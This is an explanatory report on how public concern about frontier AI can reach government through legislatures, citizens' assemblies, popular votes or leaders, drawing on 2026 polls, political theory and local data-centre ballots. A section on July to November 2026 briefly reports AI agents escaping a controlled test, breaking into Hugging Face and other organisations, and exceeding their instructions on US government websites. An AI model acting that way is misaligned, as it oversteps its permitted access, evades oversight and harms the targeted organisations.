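# Citizens' assemblies and public concern about frontier AI

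## Public concern about frontier AI and how it can reach government

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work of building their successors. A single general-purpose system can write software, answer medical questions and carry out long tasks on the internet. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, build these systems, and they improve them so quickly that the most advanced model becomes ordinary within a year.

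A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people, usually 40 to 200, chosen by lottery to mirror a population. They meet over several days or weekends, learn about a public question and agree on written recommendations. An assembly is one of four ways that worry about frontier AI can influence a decision, along with elected representatives, popular votes and action by a leader.

### What people fear

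Jobs come up in almost every survey. In a June survey by Pew Research Center (2026), 71% of Americans expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in August 2024. People also fear misuse, where someone uses a capable model to harm others, for instance by breaking into a power company's computers. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, and even more worry that somebody will use the models to do it.

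Some people fear that humans could lose control of AI. AI systems already do part of the research that produces the next AI systems. If each generation speeds up work on the next (researchers call this recursive self-improvement), capabilities could grow faster than anyone's ability to check what a system is doing. The feared end point is superintelligence, an AI far beyond the best human minds in virtually every field. Business Standard reports in *Is AI development outpacing human control?* that OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman argue that even a system designed to follow instructions could become hard to control at that level. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist and Nobel laureate, estimates a 10 to 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity, though there is no track record against which to check such an estimate.

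Some critics think this fear is misplaced. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, quoted by the progressive news site Common Dreams, sees no prospect of superintelligence and thinks the danger comes from the people who control the technology. Many Americans share at least the second part of her view. In a May poll by CBS News (2026), 78% said that AI companies were encouraging the use of AI to give themselves more power. The two fears can call for opposite remedies. A single strong authority over all frontier work might reassure people who fear loss of control but alarm those who fear concentrated power.

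Concern about everyday AI products differs from concern about frontier AI, though surveys often combine the two and worries about jobs belong to both. Pew's long-running question asks about the increased use of AI "in daily life", and 52% were more concerned than excited in June 2026, the same share as in summer 2023. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 69% expected AI to harm personal privacy and data security over the next ten years, and 61% expected it to harm children's safety online. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 72% of adults have used a major AI tool, but fewer than one in ten would let AI make unsupervised decisions about hiring, loans or parole. A law on chatbots for children or on automated lending would address such worries without affecting how the next frontier model is trained.

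### The alarm of July to November 2026

On 21 July OpenAI announced that its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision, had escaped a controlled test and broken into the AI company Hugging Face. Neither company knew at first (The Straits Times, *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*). KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists further breaches during testing: Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its model Claude had hacked three organisations, a breach by Meta's model followed on 5 August, and Google reported three on 18 September. By early September both OpenAI and Anthropic had paused some training (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace, and OpenAI's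 Sam Altman agreed within hours. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, written with Audrey Tang, Landemore (2026) also mentions more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies who urged Washington to back an international slowdown. Later that month OpenAI halted training of its latest models, hours after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions on US government websites. This was its second halt in three months (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). In late November Meta's AI chief, Alexander Wang, warned that people could lose control of self-improving AI. Geoffrey Hinton had by then said Congress had "maybe a year" to act. On 30 November Amodei put off training Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks, and Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence.

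### What the polls measure

Ipsos polled 1,277 US adults online for Reuters in the four days to 20 September, in the middle of these events. 55% thought slowing down AI development would be a good thing and 13% a bad thing, while nearly a third were unsure or did not answer. Given a choice between safe and responsible development and staying ahead of the rest of the world, 73% chose safe and responsible development and 23% chose staying ahead.

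Americans' unease about the pace of AI predates the summer's incidents. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% held that view in February, months before the Hugging Face attack. In October the share was 64%, according to a survey by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). The two pollsters offered different answer options, so the one-point gap is weak evidence of whether opinion changed.

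The Annenberg survey is the most useful on regulation because it gives the full wording. Between 16 June and 19 July, the centre asked 1,320 adults whether government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. Of these, 68% said "too little", 22% "about right" and 8% "too much", with a margin of error of about 3.5 points. A large majority therefore wanted more regulation of some kind, by some government. In an earlier wave (February to March, 1,330 adults), the centre asked whether the federal government or the states should take the lead. The federal government was the choice of 52% and the states of 15%, while 33% were not sure.

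Other polls offered different answer options and got different results. In December 2025, a survey asked 1,001 registered voters to pick one overseer for AI. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that 28% chose the tech industry itself, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. In May 2026, the same polling firms asked 1,002 voters how much responsibility each body should have. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that 54% gave "a great deal" to the industry, 51% to the federal government and 39% to the states. Nearly 8 in 10 of those voters said it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to act.

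What the rules should contain is just as unsettled. In a September CBS News poll of 2,051 adults, very few wanted AI stopped completely; people wanted it slowed. The same month, *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (Common Dreams, 2026) reported large support for a bill that would pause advanced development and ban superintelligence. Both results can be true, because a pause is temporary and a voter can want a ban on superintelligence while hoping for better medicines from lesser systems. But a legislator who followed one poll would write a very different law from one who followed the other.

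A September poll of 1,502 registered voters found that both Democrats and Republicans wanted the public, not Silicon Valley billionaires, to decide the future of AI. But AI came last of the 13 issues those voters said they cared about, as Gold (2026) reports in *The public wants a say in AI development*. The poll was for a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a former congressional candidate whom the AI industry had targeted. Bores had no obvious reason to want AI to rank last, which makes the result easier to believe. Frazier (2026) concludes in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance* that polling gives only broad indications of how the public may judge particular proposals. All these surveys are American, and a government elsewhere would need its own.

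### Distrust is a second problem

Fear of AI and distrust of the people in charge of it are easy to confuse in polls, because both lead people to say they are worried. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) treats them as two crises of confidence, one in AI and one in the institutions that build and govern it. The evidence for distrust is strong. About 63% of voters lack faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, according to Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, and that share has barely changed since 2023. About 4 in 10 Americans trust neither major party on AI. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm.

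The distinction matters because a remedy for one problem can leave the other unsolved. Better-secured models would not reassure a citizen who believes that companies write their own rules, and a regulator whom everyone trusted could still fail to contain a dangerous system. A public process also takes on the reputation of whoever convenes it, so an assembly set up by a distrusted ministry or an AI company starts at a disadvantage, however well it treats its members.

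### Four routes into government

Public concern about frontier AI ordinarily reaches government through elected representatives. This report calls this mediated representation, meaning rule through bodies that stand between public opinion and decisions and that must debate, give reasons and answer for the result. Representatives hear concerns through constituents, parties, hearings and the press, and turn them into bills that opponents can amend. For example, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would prohibit superintelligent systems, pause advanced development until federal safety rules exist, and create a Cabinet-level agency. A member of Congress can accept one of those three parts and reject the others, but someone answering a poll on the whole bill can't.

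A citizens' assembly is a kind of mini-public, a group of ordinary people chosen by lottery to mirror a population, who learn about and discuss a public question. The lottery, called sortition, usually has quotas for traits such as age, sex and region. The body that convenes the assembly gives it a mandate, which consists of the written question and the assembly's powers and limits. In a deliberative poll, another kind of mini-public, members answer the same survey before and after discussion and write no joint recommendations. Most assemblies advise a single city, region or parliament, but Landemore, a political scientist at Yale, and Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, want one that represents all of humanity and is independent of both AI laboratories and national governments.

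In a popular vote, the whole electorate decides a question without a discussion group. This is the most straightforward kind of plebiscitary response, a decision that rests on the people's direct yes-or-no verdict on a question or a leader. Someone has to write the question beforehand, and voters can only accept or reject it. The closest examples so far are the local ballots of 2026 on data centres, the buildings that house the computers for AI. An election can also become plebiscitary when a candidate treats victory as approval of whatever he or she does next.

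The last route is the leader-driven response, in which the head of a government or company decides on their own authority, with little prior debate in a representative body. Its advantage is speed. Amodei delayed Anthropic's next model without a vote in any legislature and announced the delay in an essay. This route includes company heads because they currently make many of the decisions that people worry about.

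These routes can combine. A legislature may convene an assembly and then put the assembly's proposal to a referendum, and a president may act on a statute that representatives passed years earlier. The four tests below therefore apply to a whole process as well as to a single route.

### Four tests of a route

A process meant to channel public concern into government has not failed just because it leaves people more worried than before, if they are also clearer about what they want done. Calming concern is a separate aim. Rose, who works at IBM, hopes that public involvement will ease anxiety and boost adoption of AI, and it may.

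A good route for public concern to reach government records what people think once they are informed. In the Annenberg survey of June and July, 24% of respondents had heard little or nothing about AI. The centre interviewed most of its respondents twice, about four months apart. Their answers on AI's future effect on the country correlated at 0.64, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else. Part of the gap between 0.64 and 1 is ordinary survey noise. The rest suggests that people have opinions but have not settled on them, and that evidence and argument might still move those opinions in either direction.

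People must also be able to turn their worry into a choice among measures that an authority could carry out, knowing the drawbacks of each. "Slow down" can currently mean a six-week delay at one company, Anthropic's new 14-day wait before it uses a frontier model to improve successors, OpenAI's idea of safeguards at successive capability thresholds, or a statutory pause. Amodei favours slowing down but calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Someone who told Ipsos that a slowdown would be good might support any of these measures or none.

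Somebody with power must then act on the assembly's recommendations or give reasons for not doing so. Uptake is what the responsible authority does with the recommendations, and it includes reasoned refusal. A legislature can meet this test by rejecting a proposal and explaining why, but not by merely thanking the members and filing the report. The employees who petitioned Washington could attract attention, but no official had to reply. A leader who acts alone can easily take action but may never explain the decision to the people it affects.

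Finally, the result must be lawful and open to revision. The rule of law requires public authorities to act under general, public rules made in advance, to respect rights and to accept review by courts, even when a large majority supports a measure. Revision matters more for frontier AI than in slower fields. A rule written in June 2026 on the assumption that agents stay inside their test environments would have needed rewriting by August. But a measure can also be too flexible. Anthropic's delay, for example, is voluntary, so the company can shorten it.

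## The arguments for representatives, assemblies, popular votes and strong leaders

Senators, assembly members and presidents all claim to speak for the public, but they mean different things by it. Political theorists have argued about the difference for more than a century, and most of today's arguments for and against each way of speaking for the public have older, more careful versions.

### Acting for people and resembling them

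Hanna Pitkin, the American political theorist who published *The Concept of Representation* in 1967, defined representing something as making it present although it is not literally there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* lists the four views of representation that she distinguished. The formalistic view concerns how representatives get their position and how they answer for what they do in it. On the descriptive view, representatives should resemble the people they represent. On the symbolic view, they need to mean something to those people, as a flag or a king does. The substantive view concerns what representatives do. Pitkin called resemblance and symbolism ways of "standing for" people, and contrasted both with "acting for" them.

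Pitkin thought resemblance useful but insufficient. A group that mirrors the population can show what the population is like, but its resemblance doesn't settle what to do. People also can't be held to account for being 52 or living in a village. For Pitkin, representation in the full sense means acting in people's interest and staying responsive to them. Representatives may use their own judgement, even against what people want at the moment, but such conflicts should be rare, and representatives owe an explanation when one arises.

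She worried more about symbols, which work as long as people believe in them, because a leader can produce that belief through pageantry and propaganda. She saw the result in fascist theory, in which the leader reshapes his followers to fit his wishes instead of answering to theirs.

Citizens' assemblies are chosen to resemble the public and legislatures are formally authorised to represent it, but neither resemblance nor authorisation guarantees that members will act for the public. An assembly that meets every quota can still write careless recommendations. *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation* (2019) argues that Pitkin's two terms miss the way a representative portrays a group *as* something. A senator does this by telling a hearing that voters are terrified of superintelligence. That portrayal only loosely fits the 2026 polls, in which most people wanted AI slowed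 and few wanted it stopped.

### Weber's elected leader

The German sociologist Max Weber argued for strong elected leaders in 1918 and 1919. *Popular sovereignty in an age of mass democracy* recounts that German politicians were then hastily improvising a new political system after the empire collapsed.

Weber argued that modern states run on trained officials, who are good at applying rules but bad at choosing goals. Officials take honour in carrying out orders, while politicians take it in accepting personal responsibility. Under mass suffrage, a party needs a disciplined organisation to win millions of votes, and that organisation will follow whoever can win. Weber thought a few people always steer any large body, so voters must be ruled either by a leader with a personal following or by professional politicians with no sense of calling.

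In *Politics as a Vocation*, Weber named tradition, law and charisma as reasons people obey. By charisma he meant personal devotion to an exceptional leader. An elected leader can draw on both law and charisma, and Abellán García (2024), in *El concepto de democracia plebiscitaria*, reads Weber's plebiscitary democracy as a type of power that combines the two. Weber wanted the whole people to elect the German president directly, so that at least one person in government would not owe their position to bargaining among the parties.

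He still wanted parliament to supervise the leader, protect civil rights, test rising politicians in serious work and remove the leader peacefully once the masses had lost trust in him. In 1919 he wrote that a president who tampered with the laws should see the gallows in front of him.

Weber's argument needs mass trust, and there is little of it on AI, since few American voters want the president to oversee it. Even voters who trusted the president might have no view on what a slowdown should involve. That wouldn't have bothered Weber, who told his colleague Robert Michels in 1908 that the will of the people was a fiction. But it is a problem for anyone who wants the public to influence the content of the rules as well as the choice of who writes them.

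### Schmitt on acclamation

Carl Schmitt, a German jurist, also thought that mass politics had changed parliament, but drew a much harsher conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Schmitt* reports that many consider him one of the most important critics of parliamentary democracy, and that his work is controversial mainly because he was actively involved with National Socialism. His arguments still need an answer because people who have never read him repeat them when a parliament seems slow.

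In *The Crisis of Parliamentary Democracy* (1923), Carl Schmitt argued that parliament rests on the belief that open discussion among independent members will bring out the truth. He thought mass parties had made this belief absurd. In his account, members voted as their party told them, committees settled the details behind closed doors, and interest groups bargained, so all parliament could still do was delay decisions. *Dictatorship and the Decline of Parliament* quotes his gibe that liberals hope to turn the decisive battle into a debate and so postpone the decision forever.

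Schmitt then separated democracy from parliament. He said that democracy means the rulers and the ruled are the same, and that a people exists only in public. In his view, a voter alone in a booth is a private person, and a hundred million private opinions are just a statistic. He therefore claimed in 1927 that the original democratic phenomenon is acclamation, in which an assembled people shouts its approval or refusal. Telos Press's *Three Forms of Democratic Political Acclamation* starts from that claim and finds modern versions of acclamation in mass-media opinion and in the likes and follows of social media.

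The jurist Richard Thoma gave Schmitt a good reply in 1925 when he argued that an institution can be worth keeping for reasons its founders didn't give. Parliament can supervise ministers and train leaders, as Weber said, even if nobody changes their mind during a debate. Schmitt's description of closed committees is more convincing today than his remedy. A legislature that settled an AI bill in private with the companies it was meant to regulate would prove him partly right.

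But Schmitt himself made the most damaging concession when he accepted, in *Legality and Legitimacy* (1932), that the people can only say yes or no, and can't advise, deliberate or discuss. The result then depends on who asks the question and when. Many of the Americans whom Ipsos polled had no firm view on slowing AI, and a crowd shouting yes or no can't express that uncertainty. Schmitt also required the people to be homogeneous, and in 1926 he accepted that democracy might have to eliminate those who didn't fit. Applied to AI, a subject that divides the experts, this requirement would turn ordinary disagreement into disloyalty.

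### Green on watching leaders

In *The Eyes of the People*, Green (2010) tries to recover something democratic from this tradition. He starts from the idea that most citizens spend most of their political lives watching. They vote now and then, and perhaps answer a poll, but otherwise they listen to people who are more active. Even when a vote or campaign succeeds, the winner is a majority or a well-organised minority, and Green thinks it is a pretence to call that group the People. Watching, however, is something that everyone without public office does together.

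Democratic theory has usually treated popular power as power over laws, which people exercise through decisions such as votes, in the hope of living under rules they helped to write. Green instead wants the people to have power over leaders, and to exercise it through what he calls the gaze, which means watching leaders to inspect and supervise them. He replaces the ideal of living under self-written rules with candour, which in his sense has little to do with sincerity. Leaders are candid to the extent that they don't control the conditions in which the public sees them. A heartfelt speech from a script fails this test, while a minister who faces hostile questions on live television does much better. Green's favourite institutional example is question time in the British parliament.

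He does not claim that watching is better than acting. He also accepts that leaders appear before the public mainly because they fear losing elections or, if called to testify, punishment. The power of the public's gaze therefore depends on votes and laws.

That concession matters for AI because voters can't remove the head of a company. Dario Amodei announced Anthropic's delay in an essay, so he chose the timing and wording, and nobody could interrupt him. Under Green's standard, he would have to explain the delay to questioners he hadn't picked, which requires a legislature with the power to summon him.

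Litvin, in *This Hearing Should Be Flipped*, objects that new media keep changing the audience, so no particular way of watching reliably gives people power. He warns of "demagogic candor": some politicians are at their best in unscripted confrontations, and a hearing designed to expose them may only supply them with clips. Even if hearings improved, scrutiny would help the public learn about its leaders without showing those leaders what the public wants done, so it is better used to supplement the other routes than to replace them.

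### Kelsen and Urbinati on parliament

Hans Kelsen, an Austrian jurist, defended parliament while Schmitt was attacking it. *Relativism and Leadership in Hans Kelsen’s Theory of Democracy* (2026) reconstructs his argument, which begins with the view that people can verify facts but can't prove that one set of values is correct. So nobody may claim a right to rule because they know what is good, and everyone has an equal claim to live under laws they accept. Unanimity can't work, since a single dissenter could undo any law, but simple majority rule comes closest to this ideal. If 60 out of 100 citizens want to change a law, majority rule leaves 40 people under a law they reject, while a two-thirds requirement would keep the old law and leave 60 people under a law they reject.

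The rest of the argument follows from the size of modern countries, where millions of people can't govern directly and so need a parliament. A lone voter has no influence, so voters also need parties. *The Essence and Value of Political Parties* (2026) opens with Kelsen's remark that it is "self-deception or hypocrisy" to believe otherwise. Each party speaks for a part of society, and the parties can bargain as long as none of them claims that it alone knows the truth. The defeated side keeps its rights because it may turn out to have been right, and the most important decisions should need the consent of at least part of that side. A democracy therefore has many leaders, who serve limited terms and whom anyone may criticise. E-International Relations adds that its leaders must therefore act in public, whereas autocrats act in secret.

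Kelsen acknowledged that parliament is the most significant limit on the ideal of freedom, and that an outvoted minority is unfree for the time being. He thought the claim that parliament simply stands in for the people was an obvious lie.

Kelsen's demand for compromise is the weak point in his argument. *Can't We All Just Get Along?* (2026) finds several arguments for it in his work and shows that most of them don't justify it. A party may bargain its way to a majority and then ignore the opposition without contradicting itself. And if compromise matters so much, it is hard to see why Kelsen favoured majority rule over a system that would force the two sides to agree. The chapter's best repair comes from the political theorist Christian Rostbøll, who holds that a majority should treat the minority as co-rulers and give them some effect on the outcome as well as a hearing. Even then, a deal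 between party leaders may not make citizens feel any freer, and two parties can easily compromise at the expense of people whom neither represents.

Kelsen's distinction between facts and values is useful on AI because compromise suits only disputes about values. How much risk to accept in return for better medicines is a question of value, so parties can sensibly compromise on it. Whether a test environment can contain a particular model is a question of fact. If one party believes a safeguard is unnecessary and the other believes it is vital, a partial safeguard is a mistake on either view.

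Nadia Urbinati, a political theorist at Columbia University, disagrees with Kelsen that representation is a regrettable substitute for direct self-government. In *Representative Democracy* (2006) she argues that it is an improvement. A direct vote settles a matter on the day, whereas citizens who elect someone for a term can follow what that person does, compare it with earlier promises, argue about it and change their minds. Between elections they keep what she calls a negative power to object and to press for repeal. Her model is the French philosopher Condorcet, whose draft constitution of 1793 would have let local assemblies force the legislature to reconsider a law.

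In *Democracy Disfigured* (2014), Urbinati argued against Green that an audience remains passive however closely it watches, and that leaders soon learn to perform for it. She concedes that her own account depends on citizens having a fairly equal chance to be heard, which money and concentrated media can destroy without any change to election rules. An industry that targets individual candidates, as the AI industry did with Alex Bores, threatens that condition.

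### Landemore and Lafont on lotteries

Hélène Landemore's *Open Democracy* (2020) starts from the complaint that hardly any voters could win office themselves, because elections favour ambitious, confident and well-connected people even when the count is fair. Neither Kelsen nor Urbinati fully answers this complaint. Landemore argues that if democracy means equal power, it should include an equal chance of holding office, which a lottery with regular rotation provides.

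Her design centres on what she calls an open mini-public, a body of perhaps 150 to 1,000 randomly chosen people who would serve long enough to set an agenda and make laws. Everyone else could send in proposals and follow the work. She expects it to reason well because its members bring different experiences and ways of tackling a problem. Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023), in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, add that recommendations from randomly chosen groups match the wider population's preferences more closely.

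Nobody votes for the members of a body chosen by lottery, so it is fair to ask who authorised them. Landemore replies that a majority can authorise the method of selection, for instance in a referendum, without choosing the individuals. Countries accept juries on similar terms. She concedes that without this kind of authorisation, such a body could be democratic in its make-up and still lack legitimacy. Its members also don't face the threat of losing the next election, so she relies instead on openness, rotation and a duty to explain decisions.

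Cristina Lafont, a philosopher at Northwestern University, thinks this is not enough. In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) she argues that self-government requires more than good laws. Citizens must also be able to see the laws as ones they could endorse on reflection, and to challenge them when they can't. She calls the opposite condition blind deference, in which people obey decision-makers they can't influence, with no particular reason to expect the decisions they would have made themselves.

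Supporters say that an assembly mirrors the people and also filters out their hasty opinions. Lafont argues that its final recommendations can't do both. Members resemble the public at the start, including in what they don't know. After several weekends of evidence and discussion, many have changed their minds, but the public has not. The more the discussion changes members' views, the less those views resemble everyone else's.

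Suppose an assembly on frontier AI begins with a narrow majority for a pause and ends with a large majority against one. A citizen at home who still wants the pause learns that people somewhat like her changed their minds, but not whether she would accept their reasons. People with her background probably voted on both sides, so she can't rely on the resemblance for guidance, but she still has to obey the assembly's decision if it is law.

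A defender of Landemore can answer that voters already defer to parliaments, whose members hear briefings the public never sees and pass bills few constituents have read. Lafont replies that candidates run on programmes and voters can vote them out. This difference is real but smaller on AI, because voters in the poll for Bores's organisation cared more about every other issue on the list. A legislator who expects to lose no votes over a subject has little to fear from ignoring the public on it.

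Lafont would keep mini-publics but use them to influence the public's thinking instead of replacing it. They could contest a settled majority opinion, expose a gap between current policy and what people think once informed, or raise a question most citizens haven't yet considered. The last of these uses fits frontier AI well.

So Lafont and Landemore disagree mainly about whether an assembly should have the power to decide. Lafont has little reason to object to an assembly that advises a legislature, which then votes and gives its reasons, but Landemore hopes for much more. Lafont's objection can apply again if ministers announce that "the people have spoken" and treat the recommendations as beyond argument. An assembly's report should therefore set out the evidence and arguments that persuaded its members, so that people who weren't there can judge the reasoning.

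### What fear changes

Urgency helps the case for leaders. If Geoffrey Hinton is right that Congress has "maybe a year", a process that takes two years is useless however fair it is. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of modern AI, told New Humanist that the world had decades to respond to climate change and may not have as long for AI. This is a good reason to let someone act early. It is a much weaker reason to let them act alone for long, since a leader's order can lapse after a few months unless the legislature renews it. An urgent case for a temporary measure often turns into a permanent measure, and the person who says there is an emergency may gain from it. (Schmitt defined the sovereign as whoever decides that there is one.)

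New Humanist warns that fear of AI could push democracies towards emergency powers and suspended freedoms, and that the damage may outlast the fear. The magazine recommends that legislators draft laws carefully, debate them in public, limit their scope and make them reversible. It rates the European Union's AI Act well on consent and due process but poorly on reversibility, because the Act requires periodic reviews but has no fixed expiry dates.

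Uncertainty about AI favours the arguments of Kelsen and Urbinati. In a 2023 survey of AI experts, reported in the same article, the median estimate was a 5% chance that superintelligence, if achieved, would lead to human extinction or permanent disempowerment within 100 years. The researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky regards death as practically certain if anyone builds it, while Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, put the risk well below 1%. The pollster YouGov found that the share of Britons who ranked AI among the three most likely causes of human extinction rose from 7% in 2022 to 17% in 2023. When expert estimates differ this widely and public opinion can shift this much in a year, Kelsen's point that the minority may be right is a practical reason to keep decisions open to revision.

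But a decision can be revised only while someone is able to revise it. A mistaken pause would cost money and delay useful medicines, but a later government could lift it, whereas a loss of control over a superintelligent system might leave nobody able to correct the error. A preference for revisable decisions therefore supports some caution about the technology. It also supports caution about new institutions, because a single permanent authority over all frontier AI could be very hard to undo.

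A remaining worry is that a calm forum filters fear out instead of expressing it. It does to some extent, as Lafont's argument implies, and that is partly its purpose. Some people are afraid because they have misunderstood something, and they would want to know. Others are afraid because they have lost control over their work before, and an organiser who dismisses their alarm will produce a report that misstates what the public thinks. Schmitt's crowd would certainly express the fear, but it could not give reasons, so a legislature would have little to act on.

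Pitkin's rule about explaining conflicts suggests a better approach, in which members write down their worries in their own words at the first session and answer a short survey that they repeat at the end. The assembly can then state in its final report which fears grew, which faded and what evidence made the difference. If alarm rises or falls sharply and nobody can explain why, the legislature should examine the briefing materials closely before relying on the result.

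## Popular votes: the data-centre ballots of 2026

The closest thing yet to a popular vote on AI took place on 3 November 2026, the day of the US midterm elections. Voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures about data centres. They chose new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to The National Law Review (2026). The one exception was in Harwood, a North Dakota town of fewer than a thousand people. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes as Democrats swept* that 21 of the votes were in Ohio.

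Other trackers give different totals, probably because they disagree about which questions to include. The polling firm Redbud Consulting counted at least 45 measures that day. The elections encyclopedia Ballotpedia had counted 47 measures for the year by 13 November, 46 of them decided in favour of limits, according to *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026). That total includes the November votes, so adding the two figures would count them twice.

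### What the measures do

The size of a data centre is usually measured by how much electricity it draws, and the most common ballot measure capped that demand, typically at 25 megawatts. According to the National Law Review, this cap roughly separates what the public thinks of as a normal data centre from the much larger "hyperscale" sites, though critics doubt that it has a clear technical basis. Meta's planned centre in Piqua, Ohio, could draw up to 1,400 megawatts, 56 times the cap that Piqua's voters approved.

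Ohio had the widest range of measures. The table groups them by the descriptions and unofficial results in WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026).

| Type of measure in Ohio | Number | Share of votes on the side of limits |
|---|---|---|
| Total ban | 3 | 76% to 82% |
| Power cap (25 megawatts, or 7.5 in Urbana) | 8 | 61% to 80% |
| Reversal of a rezoning decision | 4 | at least 79% |
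| Extra zoning review for large developments | 2 | 53% and 60% |
| Citywide vote on each large project | 1 | 54.6% |
| Approval of a deal with a developer (rejected) | 1 | 82% |
| Noise rules, and financial guarantees from developers who seek tax breaks | 1 | 87% |
| Advisory question on allowing data centres (rejected) | 1 | 87% |

Proposals for extra reviews and citywide votes won by much smaller margins than total bans did. Each town voted only on its own proposal, so the margins don't show that Ohioans prefer bans.

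Measures in other states also differed in how long they last. Voters in Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into their city charter, while some places adopted moratoria (temporary halts) for periods such as 180 days. Ottawa, Kansas, prohibited data centres above 25 megawatts for ten years, with 71.85% in favour.

Some press coverage made the votes sound more drastic than they were. The headline of The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) is wrong, and the article mentions only "at least six" places that banned construction outright. The news organisation Capital B wrote that voters everywhere except Harwood had banned construction or halted all planned facilities. In Ohio, only 3 of the 21 measures were total bans. WOWO's *Data Center Industry Reassesses Ohio After Voters Reject 21 Local Ballot Measures* reaches 11 by counting power caps as bans.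 Counting them is defensible because a cap keeps out the largest sites, but people who campaigned for one may not see it as a ban. "We’re not saying that no data center can be here," one Ottawa organiser told a local television reporter, O’Shea Becker, in *Citizen-led effort ends in landslide win for Ottawa hyperscale data center ban*.

### Campaigns, money and margins

Citizens, councils and courts all helped to put these questions to voters. In an initiative, citizens collect signatures to propose a new rule. A referendum lets voters overturn something that lawmakers have already passed, according to MultiState, a firm that tracks state policy. Councils can also refer questions to voters. Capital B reports that more than half of the November measures began as citizens' initiatives. In Ohio, a volunteer group called Conserve Ohio worked with local campaigners on 10 charter amendments, which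 helps to explain why so many towns voted on the same 25-megawatt threshold.

Capital B reports that 77% of voters across all the measures opposed data-centre development, a total that gives large towns more weight than small ones. The campaign group Data Center Resistance says that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1. The group was on the winning side and had reason to stress the gap, so its figure needs independent confirmation. If it is even roughly right, the industry lost heavily despite spending far more than its opponents.

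The towns that voted were also not typical, because a measure usually reaches the ballot where somebody has proposed a data centre and neighbours have organised against it. FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) reports a statewide October poll by Ohio Northern University in which 55% of Ohio adults opposed data-centre construction in their communities and 57% supported legal restrictions and megawatt caps. These majorities were much smaller than those in most of the towns.

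National opinion has nevertheless turned quickly against data centres. Xataka's *EEUU ha votado en masa contra los centros de datos* reports that Gallup found 70% of Americans against a local data centre in May 2026, up from 47% in late 2025. It also cites polling by the energy news company Heatmap, in which support fell from 43% to 21% in about a year.

### Harwood and the December votes

Harwood residents voted 325 to 105 against a measure that would have required independent reviews and public hearings for large projects in future. The mayor and the local chamber of commerce had campaigned against the measure. It would not have affected the $3 billion data centre that Applied Digital was already building in the city. One councilman told Bloomberg that if the project was going to happen anyway, the city should benefit from it, according to The Straits Times' *US midterms*.

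A second town sided with a developer on 1 December, when voters in Clarksville, Arkansas, allowed their local government to issue up to $55 billion in bonds for a data-centre project (Platt, 2026, *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town*). McCauley points out that the two measures concerned financing and were not a direct vote on whether to build. Construction had begun earlier in the year.

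In both towns, saying no to the developer could have cost money without removing the building, which may partly explain the difference from Ohio. But two towns are weak evidence, and Piqua voted for its cap even though its commissioners had already approved Meta's project.

Hollis, Maine, will vote on a moratorium on 8 December, and North Dakota has another local vote on 15 December. Coweta County, Georgia, will vote on 12 January 2027.

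### The case for putting it to a vote

Most of these votes changed the law. Wilmington's voters reversed four rezoning decisions that covered more than 500 acres. A charter amendment ranks above a council's ordinary rules, so a new council can't quietly repeal it. In Ottawa, only the voters can amend or repeal the limit during its ten years. The exception is an advisory question like the one in Monroeville, Ohio, which showed the village council what residents thought but did not oblige it to act. None of the mini-publics described so far can change the law, and petitions have even less power.

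Participation is also far wider than in any assembly. About 430 people voted in Harwood, close to half the population. Nobody there had to trust that a hundred strangers had weighed the evidence well, so Cristina Lafont's worry about blind deference hardly arises. Everyone could vote, and anyone could try to persuade the neighbours. The Ottawa campaign brought together a Democrat and a Republican who had both come to want the same ordinance. One of them wrote it, whereas Schmitt's crowd can only shout its answer to somebody else's question.

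Finally, officials can't easily ignore the result. Piqua's voters removed three commissioners who had backed Meta's project, including the mayor, each by at least 70%. Urbana's voters recalled their mayor. The votes also drew a quicker response from the industry than years of complaints at zoning meetings had. A spokesman for the Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade association, conceded that companies needed to earn communities' trust before building anything. Another industry group announced a voluntary pledge on transparency and on strain on local power and water, according to WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities with ballot*.

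A vote can also give residents time to think. Some Ottawa residents said they didn't know enough about the effects of a data centre to feel comfortable with one, and the organisers see the ten-year limit as time to get answers. Voting "not yet" is a reasonable choice for people who face an unfamiliar project and a developer in a hurry.

### What a yes or no records

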